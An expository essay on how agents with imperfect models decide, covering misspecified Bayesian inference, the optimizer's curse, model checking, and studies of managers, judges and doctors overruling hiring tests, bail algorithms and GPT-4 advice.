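An agent that outputs only zeros has an interactivity close to zero, because its future behaviour is simple even without knowledge of its past. An agent that outputs a thousand coin tosses also has an interactivity close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict them. Interactivity is high only if the agent's future behaviour is complex and its past makes that behaviour predictable.

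Their first theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity, C:

$$\alpha C - c < \max I_T \le C + c$$

where α is a fraction below 1 and c is a constant. An agent can therefore always use more capacity to score higher.

It is less clear that the score measures adaptation. A music box with a long random tune would score close to the maximum for its size, because the tune is complex and anyone who has heard it once can predict the rest. The box adapts to nothing, but Lewandowski and colleagues count any change in internal state as learning, so its turning cylinder would qualify. The upper limit also seems to hold only if the agent's inputs are not themselves complex. A machine with almost no memory that echoed the music box would score about the same as the box, since its behaviour includes what it hears.

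No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use a second version of the measure for their learning agent. The agent has a predictor that forecasts the agent's future inputs and outputs. The agent's score is the total error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the total error of a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's errors over the next ten steps add up to 8 and the learning copy's add up to 3, the score is 5. This version handles the music box, because a predictor that has already learned the tune can't improve by learning more.

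The second theorem is that an agent pursuing this score is limited by its capacity and is "suboptimal if it stops learning". The proof of the second part has two cases. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make identical errors and the score is zero. If the agent's way of choosing actions stops changing, its actions settle into a pattern that the predictor can learn once and for all, and the score falls.

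This is correct, but it nearly follows from the definition. Suppose we score the cook by how much better she predicts the next ten eggs than a twin who has stopped learning. A cook who already knows everything about eggs would score zero, while one who kept moving to unfamiliar farms would score well. If her goal is to feed her guests, she can reasonably stop learning about eggs once she knows both seasonal rates. The theorem is about agents that want to keep learning, and it doesn't show that an agent with some other goal has to. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn other useful behaviour.

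They also tested whether neural networks could keep the score up. The test had no outside world, so the agent saw only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. It had to choose actions that its predictor could learn but had not yet learned. At each step it imagined its next ten actions, compared the frozen predictor with the learning one, and adjusted its network to increase the difference. The predictor was always linear, meaning it only multiplied numbers by weights and added them up. The network that chose the actions was either linear or used ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are standard in modern networks.

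The linear networks sustained their score. Their actions looked like a wave whose shape kept changing, so a fixed linear rule could predict them only briefly before it needed adjusting. Making the networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot. The ReLU networks' score collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure.

This is unexpected, because ReLU networks can represent many more functions than linear ones. But the result doesn't show that ReLU networks are worse at adapting in general. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that instability in the training method may partly explain the collapse, since looking ten steps ahead with a four-layer network is like training one with 40 layers. A linear predictor may also be a better match for linear actions. The experiment does show that having more theoretical capacity doesn't guarantee an agent can keep using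 it.

### People are part of the world too

The cook's brain is finite, so she can't store the state of everything that might affect dinner or compute its consequences in time. A contrary guest can also read any prediction she writes down about him and do something else. These limits apply to her beliefs at any given moment, as they do to a decision table or a trained network. No fixed model held by an agent inside the world can be complete, whether the agent is a person or a machine.

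People cope with this by changing their models, but a program can do that too, as Wong and colleagues' system does. The limits that come from being part of the world are therefore no reason to prefer a person to such a system, though they are a good reason to prefer the system to a single permanent table.

Greater size doesn't give machines a decisive advantage either. In the Game of Life, the number of cells an agent has to know grows with the square of how far ahead it looks, so a machine with a hundred times the cook's memory could look only about ten times as far ahead. People do have one small advantage under the argument from self-reference, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to find out what it will predict, while a cook can keep her guess to herself. But a machine's owners could match this by keeping its code secret, and secrecy has little to do with good judgement.

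These arguments support the superiority of human judgement only if we add the premise that people can choose what to leave out of a model, or notice what they have wrongly left out, better than any program with similar resources could. Jaeger and colleagues defend a similar premise when they argue that no algorithm can fully capture how living things pick out what is relevant. A weaker premise, that people are better at this than current programs, would support a correspondingly weaker conclusion. Neither premise follows from people being part of the world, since programs are part of it too. Demski and Garrabrant's remark about mathematicians could become evidence for the weaker premise if someone showed that programs judge unproved statements less well than mathematicians with the same knowledge and time.

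## How a model fails when the truth lies outside it

An agent that is smaller than its world usually has a misspecified model, so it matters what happens when Bayes' rule is applied to one. The cook who allowed for only three rates of rotten eggs, 5%, 20% and 50%, became almost certain of 20% when the real rate was 12%. This looks odd because 12% is closer to 5% than to 20%.

### The nearest hypothesis

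Bayes' rule favours the hypothesis that predicts best, and the usual measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let q(x) be the true probability of an observation x, and let p_h(x) be the probability that hypothesis h gives it. The divergence of h from the truth is

$$D(h) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p_h(x)}$$

It is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. For the cook, it is 0.023 for the 20% hypothesis, 0.038 for the 5% hypothesis and 0.326 for the 50% hypothesis. The 5% hypothesis does worse than the 20% one because it greatly understates how common rotten eggs are, and the logarithm penalises that heavily.

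Each hypothesis loses ground to the nearest one at a rate set by the gap between their divergences. After n observations, its weight relative to the nearest has typically shrunk by a factor of about

$$e^{-n\,(D(h)-D_{\min})}$$

If the cook starts with equal weights and 60 of her first 500 eggs are rotten, the 20% hypothesis ends up about 1,900 times as probable as the 5% one. If only 55 are rotten, the two are about equally probable, so she may need several thousand eggs to settle on 20%.

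Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief ends up confined to the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to much richer classes of hypotheses. But Berk's set can contain more than one hypothesis, and he gave an example in which belief never settles within it.

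### A fair coin that the model excludes

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but allows for only two possibilities, a one-third chance of heads or a two-thirds chance. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them, so the odds after any number of tosses are

$$2^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

After 100 tosses, a difference of ten between heads and tails is ordinary. It gives odds of 1,024 to one, and about 37% of all sequences produce odds at least that high for one of the two false hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, a typical difference of 100 gives odds of about 10³⁰ to one. However long the tossing continues, the difference will keep returning to zero and changing sign, so the person will keep switching from being practically certain of one false hypothesis to being practically certain of the other.

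More evidence makes the predictions worse here. Before the first toss, the person believes the two hypotheses equally and gives heads a probability of one half, which is correct. After 100 tosses, that probability is often close to one-third or two-thirds.

As with Solomonoff's method, the total logarithmic error can still exceed that of any hypothesis on the list by only a limited amount. For the coin the limit is ln 2, but this doesn't ensure good predictions when every hypothesis on the list is bad. Demski and Garrabrant also note that probabilities may not match frequencies, and that estimates of an average and conclusions about hidden quantities or causes may be arbitrarily bad.

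### Good predictions and bad decisions

The divergence weights each kind of observation by how much it affects prediction, not by what is at stake. Suppose each of the cook's dinners uses six eggs and has one guest, and that 12% of eggs are rotten and 2% of guests are allergic. One hypothesis is right about the eggs but puts allergies at 0.1%. Another is right about allergies but puts rotten eggs at 20%. The first has a divergence of 0.041 per dinner and the second 0.135, so Bayes' rule will come to favour the first.

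The cook will then serve omelets. With the utilities used earlier, −100 for an omelet served to an allergic guest and 4 for rice, she should cook rice. She would have done so had she used the hypothesis she rejected, even though it describes her dinners less well than the one she accepted.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (shorter journal version 2017) that a model may fail even when the hypothesis nearest the truth is also the most useful one. In their simplest experiment, the task is to predict y from x, although y doesn't depend on x. A coin toss decides each data point. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero.

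The hypotheses are curves, from a flat line to a polynomial of degree 50, and all assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, which is false because half the points have no noise. But they include the flat line at zero, which is the hypothesis nearest to the truth, gives the best predictions of y, and starts with a substantial prior probability.

The noiseless points make Bayes' rule do worse, even though they lie exactly on this line. Given 100 points, it produces a curve that wiggles to fit the noise, and with more data it puts most of its weight on increasingly complex curves. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points, the same method worked very well.

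They trace the failure to blending hypotheses. A Bayesian forecast is a weighted average over many curves. If the curves agree at zero and differ elsewhere, the average is precise at zero and vague elsewhere. That pattern fits these data, but no single hypothesis in the class can produce it. The blend therefore has an excellent logarithmic score, better than that of the nearest hypothesis, even though its central prediction of y is poor.

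In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, y depended on four variables, and the model class allowed for up to 50 or up to 100. Bayes' rule eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra variables did no harm. Several standard alternatives to Bayes' rule, including cross-validation, also had serious problems in this set-up. These results suggest that a longer list of possibilities is not always safer, but Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data cause the same trouble needs further study.

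### Learning less from each observation

Their remedy is to make the data count for less. They raise the probability of the evidence to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(h)\,P(e \mid h)^{\eta}$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Their method goes through the data in order and chooses the η that would have best predicted each next point. One version scores the hypotheses individually and then averages the scores, so a blend that predicts better than its parts does not get a better score. In the experiment with curves, this version chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than Bayes' rule.

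A lower learning rate doesn't stop the person with the coin from becoming overconfident. At a rate of 0.4, a difference of ten between the numbers of heads and tails gives odds of 16 to one instead of 1,024 to one, but a difference of 100 still gives about a trillion to one.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, which they revised in October 2025, study a different kind of caution that does work for the coin. After each observation, the person moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one that Bayes' rule recommends:

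$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma)\times\text{old belief} + \gamma\times\text{Bayesian belief}$$

If someone is evenly split between the two hypotheses and the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the two-thirds hypothesis to 67%. With a learning rate of γ = 0.1, it rises to just under 52%. Bervoets and colleagues prove that if γ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, such as 1/n, the person's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of hypotheses. For the coin, that is an equal mixture, which predicts heads with probability one half. The cook could mix her 5% and 20% hypotheses to predict exactly 12%. When a single hypothesis is nearest the truth, however, Bervoets and colleagues show that a lower learning rate leads to the same result as Bayes' rule. That result suited Grünwald and van Ommen, who wanted the predictions to converge to the flat line.

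Caution of this kind can also make a judgement worse. Suppose the cook judges whether a farm's hens are healthy by the colour of the yolks. Healthy hens lay dark yolks two times in three, and sick hens one time in three. The cook has this backwards and thinks it is one in ten for healthy hens and nine in ten for sick ones. If the hens are healthy, Bayes' rule will make her certain that they are sick. The cautious rule leaves her with a probability of 7/24, about 29%, that they are healthy, which is still wrong but less so. Now suppose she has the direction right and only exaggerates, with nine in ten for healthy hens and one in ten for sick ones. Her model is still false, but Bayes' rule makes her certain of the right answer, while the cautious rule leaves her at 17/24, about 71%.

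These numbers come from an example by Bervoets and colleagues, and they show that nobody can pick the better rule without knowing something about how the model is wrong. Bervoets and colleagues also cite a review of experiments in which people reacted less to new information the more of it they had already seen. Psychologists usually class this as a bias. It can be an advantage when the model is misspecified, though that doesn't mean people do it for that reason.

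All of this assumes that the person's actions don't affect the data. But an agent that acts on a false model may change what it observes. Suppose a café owner believes that her town is either busy or quiet, and underestimates how much higher prices put customers off. When she thinks the town is busy, she raises her prices, customers stay away, and the town looks quiet. She then lowers her prices, customers return, and it looks busy again. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that such an agent's actions sometimes never settle.

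### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

A model can mislead a decision-maker even if its estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With four options it is 1.03 too high, and with ten it is 1.54 too high.

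The reason applies whenever a person picks the option with the highest estimate. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The error in its estimate (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

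The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. The table gives Smith and Winkler's results for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart, taken from their 2007 correction of a mistake in their original simulation.

| Distance between options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

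The statistician Andrew Gelman emphasises in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse is the inflated estimate and that the choice itself need not be bad. In the first row, the disappointment is largest although it makes no difference which option the person picks. Gelman compares the optimizer's curse to the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost.

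The choice can suffer too if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose options of a certain kind are usually worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 6 with a typical error of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 7 with a typical error of 2. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with the prior, which is what one expected beforehand. This gives 5.8 for the first option and 5.4 for the second, so the first is the better choice despite its lower estimate. The method removes the curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where one is supposed to get the prior.

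Ben-Haim prefers to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. If the minimum is 5, the first option can tolerate twice its typical error and the second only its typical error, so the first is better. If the minimum is 6.5, the first option falls short even with no error, so the second is better. This method needs no prior, but someone still has to judge how large the errors might be.

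### When a wrong model chooses well

Many decisions barely change when the model is somewhat wrong. The cook believes that 20% of eggs are rotten, so she breaks the sixth egg into a saucer. At the true rate of 12%, the saucer is worth 5.38, the bowl 5.28 and throwing the egg away 4.82. The saucer is still the best choice, and she would have chosen it with any belief between 10% and about 58%. Even if she had believed the rate was 5% and used the bowl, she would have lost only 0.10 per breakfast, less than 2% of the value.

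Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. It is common when people choose a quantity, because the value of a choice usually changes slowly near its peak. Suppose a custard baked for exactly the right time is worth 10, and its value falls by 0.1 times the square of the error in minutes. A one-minute error then lowers the value by 0.1, a two-minute error by 0.4, and a five-minute error by 2.5.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say that every model in use in social science is false, but that inference from one can still be reliable if the model is close enough to what it represents in the respects that matter. They say the harm from misspecification ranges "from non-existent to profound", depending on the case.

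This is a good answer to the claim that a false model must give bad advice, and it explains why simple models are so useful. But we can't know that a maximum is flat without knowing the real payoffs. A flat maximum protects people from small errors in the listed numbers, but not from leaving out an outcome that matters a great deal. The cook's table correctly showed that confusing the bowl with the saucer would make little difference to the eggs, but it couldn't show that both were about 100 worse than rice for an allergic guest.

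### Noticing that the model is wrong

Since the harm varies so much, it would help to know when a model is badly wrong. Bayes' rule doesn't show this, because it only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another. The person with the coin can be 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis, and that figure doesn't indicate that the model is wrong.

One can calculate how improbable the data were under the model as a whole, but improbability alone means little. Even under the correct hypothesis, any exact sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. One has to choose a feature of the data and ask whether the model would usually reproduce it. Statisticians do this with posterior predictive checks. They fit the model, use it to simulate many new data sets of the same size, and compare these with the real one. If T is the chosen feature, y the real data and y^rep a simulated set,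 the check calculates

$$\Pr\big(T(y^{rep}) > T(y) \mid y\big)$$

A figure close to 0 or 1 indicates a poor fit. Suppose the coin lands heads 55 times in 100. The fitted model will almost certainly use the two-thirds hypothesis, so the simulated sets average about 67 heads, and only about 1% of them have 55 or fewer.

Suppose instead that there are exactly 50 heads. Belief is then evenly split, so half of the simulated sets have around 33 heads and the other half around 67. The real figure falls in the middle, so checking the number of heads reveals no problem. Checking the distance from 50 would reveal it, because only about one simulated set in 4,500 has exactly 50 heads. Gelman and Shalizi report a real case in which some models of social networks matched the observed data on average by producing a mixture of two sorts of network that both looked nothing like the real one.

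Their main example is Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. The first model assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted model showed that this was wrong, so the researchers let the effect vary. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed when they added ethnic groups, so they extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

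Gelman and Shalizi therefore describe model checking as a non-Bayesian step. It can lead someone to reject a model before they have a better one. For example, physicists knew by 1900 that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, but they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of comments on Mayo's book, notes that Gelman himself considers this philosophy underdeveloped.

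Checking a model goes outside Bayes' rule, but a program could still do it, running a thousand checks after every observation and raising an alarm when one failed. The cautious rule of Bervoets and colleagues supplies another test, since beliefs that never settle on a single hypothesis are a sign that the model is misspecified, though they leave for future research how long to wait and how much movement to allow. No one has found a general way to automate deciding which failures matter. With enough data, some check will reject any model. The cook's 20% hypothesis predicts about 100 rotten eggs in 500, so a count of 60 is far too low, but correcting the hypothesis wouldn't change what she does with the sixth egg. Gelman and Shalizi advise designing each check to catch an error that would spoil a particular conclusion, which requires some idea of what the error might be.

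Passing a check is also weak evidence for a model unless a wrong model would probably have failed it. Some statisticians argue that posterior predictive checks are too lenient, partly because they test the model against the same data it was fitted to. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge the dispute, and reply that both sides accept the need to test a model even when there is no specific rival to compare it with.

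Better checks would help the person with the coin more than the cook, because the cook's records of good and rotten eggs contain nothing about her guests.

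## Whether people do better than formulas when something unforeseen happens

A cook can take account of a remark about an allergy, which a formula based on her records would leave out. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of this advantage in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg will rightly ignore the prediction, because the formula has no variable for broken legs.

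Meehl's main finding, however, was that formulas did at least as well as experts in nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed. The studies compared predictions by experts and formulas of things such as how well students would do in training.

These two points are compatible if broken-leg cases are rare. Most of the evidence since 1954 is about ordinary cases, so it can't settle whether people do better in unusual ones. In the most relevant studies, people see a formula's recommendation and may overrule it.

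### Ordinary cases

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, experts did about as well as formulas, though expert judgement was usually more expensive.

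The formulas don't even have to be good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) distinguishes proper linear models, whose weights are the best fit to the data, from improper ones, whose weights are chosen another way, such as by intuition. In one of his examples, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the real grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

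| Method | Correlation with real grades |
|---|---|
| The judges themselves, on average | 0.33 |
| A formula fitted to each judge's predictions, on average | 0.50 |
| Random weights with the right sign, on average | 0.51 |
| Best-fitting weights, tested on new students | 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |

A formula that imitated a judge usually did better than the judge because, unlike the judge, it used the same weights every time. Equal weights did slightly better than weights fitted to data.

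People still had to choose the ten facts and know whether each one pointed to better or worse grades. They had therefore solved the relevance problem before the formulas outperformed human judgement. Dawes thought people were good at this part of the task and bad at adding up the results.

### Why crude rules last

Equal weights can beat fitted ones because of how prediction errors arise. Suppose a method produces the prediction ŷ from a random sample of data, and the quantity it is trying to predict, y, varies around a true average μ with variance σ². The expected squared error is then

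$$E[(y-\hat y)^2] = (E[\hat y]-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) + \sigma^2$$

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the method is off on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its predictions would change with a different sample. The third is noise that no method can remove. Fitting more weights usually reduces bias but increases variance, especially when data are scarce.

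Suppose the cook buys from four farms where 8%, 10%, 14% and 16% of the eggs are rotten, and has records of 20 eggs from each. If she estimates each farm's rate from its own eggs, her estimates are unbiased, but 20 eggs are so few that the variance averages 0.0052. If she estimates a single rate from all 80 eggs, the squared bias averages 0.0010 and the variance is 0.0013, for a total error of 0.0023. The single rate has less than half the error of the separate estimates, although its assumption that the farms are the same is false. Separate estimates become better only once she has about 79 eggs from each farm.

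Investors face a much larger version of this problem. To apply standard portfolio theory, they must estimate the average return of every asset and the variances and covariances of those returns, which comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 ways of computing the best portfolio with dividing the money equally. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven data sets. They calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

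The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton made this into a general argument for simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). One heuristic, take-the-best, judges which of two cities is larger by checking clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the capital or has a top football team. It stops at the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest. In a 1999 test by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein on 20 real data sets, take-the-best chose correctly in 71% of new cases, compared with 68% for multiple regression, which weighs every clue. Regression had been slightly better on the data used to fit it. Gigerenzer holds that in Savage's large worlds, where nobody knows the right probabilities, people often do better by ignoring information than by trying to optimise. *Psychological AI* (2023) applies the same idea to predicting who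 will miss a court date. The method it describes selects a few variables, fits their weights and then rounds them, giving up precision to predict better.

Later work has weakened both results. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that the optimised portfolios did badly because their average returns were estimated from short stretches of recent data. It found that optimised portfolios based on longer histories usually beat equal division. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) showed that rules like take-the-best correspond to Bayesian models with infinitely strong priors. Priors of moderate strength predicted better, so it was best to give the extra information some weight. The cook's error with the eggs also falls, from 0.0023 to 0.0021, if she starts from the shared rate and moves each farm's estimate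 a fifth of the way towards its own record.

Crude rules are therefore a good choice when data are scarce, though seldom the best possible one. They are less useful against unforeseen events than Gigerenzer's talk of large worlds suggests, because the argument from bias and variance assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. An investor who divides money equally among 25 companies has some protection from surprises, since the collapse of any one company costs at most 4% of the total. But that protection comes from spreading the money, so a rule that picks a single option doesn't provide it. Treating options alike also doesn't help when a surprise affects all of them, as when a cook has eggs from four farms and a guest can't eat eggs.

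### Real and imagined broken legs

People are supposed to be able to handle unforeseen events, an ability that crude and sophisticated formulas both lack. How much this helps depends on how well people can tell real exceptions from ordinary cases that only feel exceptional.

Suppose a formula predicts correctly in 80% of cases but is always wrong in the 2% of cases that involve something like a broken leg. An expert who overrules it only in those cases raises accuracy to 82%. If she also overrules it in another 8% of cases, where nothing unusual has happened, accuracy falls to about 77%. Her overruling lowers accuracy overall if she makes more than about three false alarms for every two real exceptions she catches.

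Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. Meehl's example of a broken leg makes deciding when to overrule a formula look easier than it usually is, because a doctor can confirm the break and it nearly always keeps a person at home. Few other reasons for overruling a formula are as certain or as decisive.

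### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They did so at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This matters to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after spending their first weeks in paid training.

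Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each pairing of a person hired with a better-rated applicant who wasn't, and divided the total by the largest number possible. For example, suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for one yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is two sixths, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

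Managers who made more exceptions to the test's ratings tended to hire workwho left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not, they should have hired better workers. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with 6% to 7% shorter job tenures. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at better-rated applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than that red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to show a real difference.

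The researchers had figures for output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that exceptions improved it by any sizeable amount. The figures therefore don't support the possible objection that the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work better.

The study's data don't include job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has turned the job down appears to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes refused offers less likely to explain the result, though they still could. The managers also weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions.

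The study is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often, but it doesn't show how many of them made exceptions that helped. A manager who overruled the test twice a year, both times for an excellent reason, would fit the overall pattern. Hoffman and colleagues add that managers' private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

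In US bail cases, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City cases to train an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced crime by about 25% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by about 42% without increasing crime.

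Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded from it that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal. Dawes found much the same thing when his formulas did better than the people they imitated. But the New York judges had not seen the new algorithm's predictions, so the study compares people with a formula and doesn't show what happens when people can correct one.

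*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

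By law, the judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. The researchers called either of these misconduct. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm may simply be more lenient, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here M_j is the misconduct rate among the people judge j released, and M_s(j) is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate.

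Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate their misconduct because the court assigned judges more or less at random among cases arising at the same time. Some judges released nearly everyone whom the algorithm rated below a certain risk, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the true rate for that group. The researchers drew a line through the results of all the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released.

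An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to detain. Releasing everyone would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that those they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released. This rough figure suggests that the judges often jailed the wrong people.

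Judges might reasonably accept more missed court dates to prevent a few terrible crimes. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse. The check is useful, but within each category it used the lowest cost available, so an offence against a person counted as an assault even if it was a murder. It therefore provides little evidence about whether some judges were good at preventing the very worst outcomes.

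The algorithm was a simple points system. When judges were compared with a more sophisticated algorithm, like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for chance, so the better judges' success was not just luck. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did and gave similar weight to the facts it used. Years of experience made no detectable difference. The only characteristic that predicted a judge's group was earlier work in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better ones.

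These comparisons need some care because the high-skill group may include some judges who did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues counted judges as low-skill only if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and put everyone else in the high-skill group.

The groups differed more clearly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored, which is where any of Meehl's "broken legs" would be found. The low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact was a particularly good sign of risk. They were more lenient than the other judges when the report from the court's pretrial officers noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to other people, although these notes did predict misconduct.

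Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on release before trial. A different judge had usually released that person. The case was shocking but gave almost no information about the next defendant. Even so, low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts, though it was back to normal by the fourth. High-skill judges showed no detectable change.

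People's reasons for overruling a formula may also have little to do with its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk was the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the negative consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed one is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

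Elections also affect whether judges follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. So a person may override a formula without having noticed anything it missed, or follow it without having checked.

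### Doctors, fact-checkers and language models

The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, in which most departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have a strong reason to get their own treatment right, so they may know when the guidelines don't apply, but they could also be overconfident.

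Experiments show that people can lose much of a good AI system's advantage when they use it. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had access to GPT-4 evidently rejected its suggestions, or failed to ask for them, too often.

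*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people checked facts with help from an AI's predictions. The participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people, who would also see its prediction.

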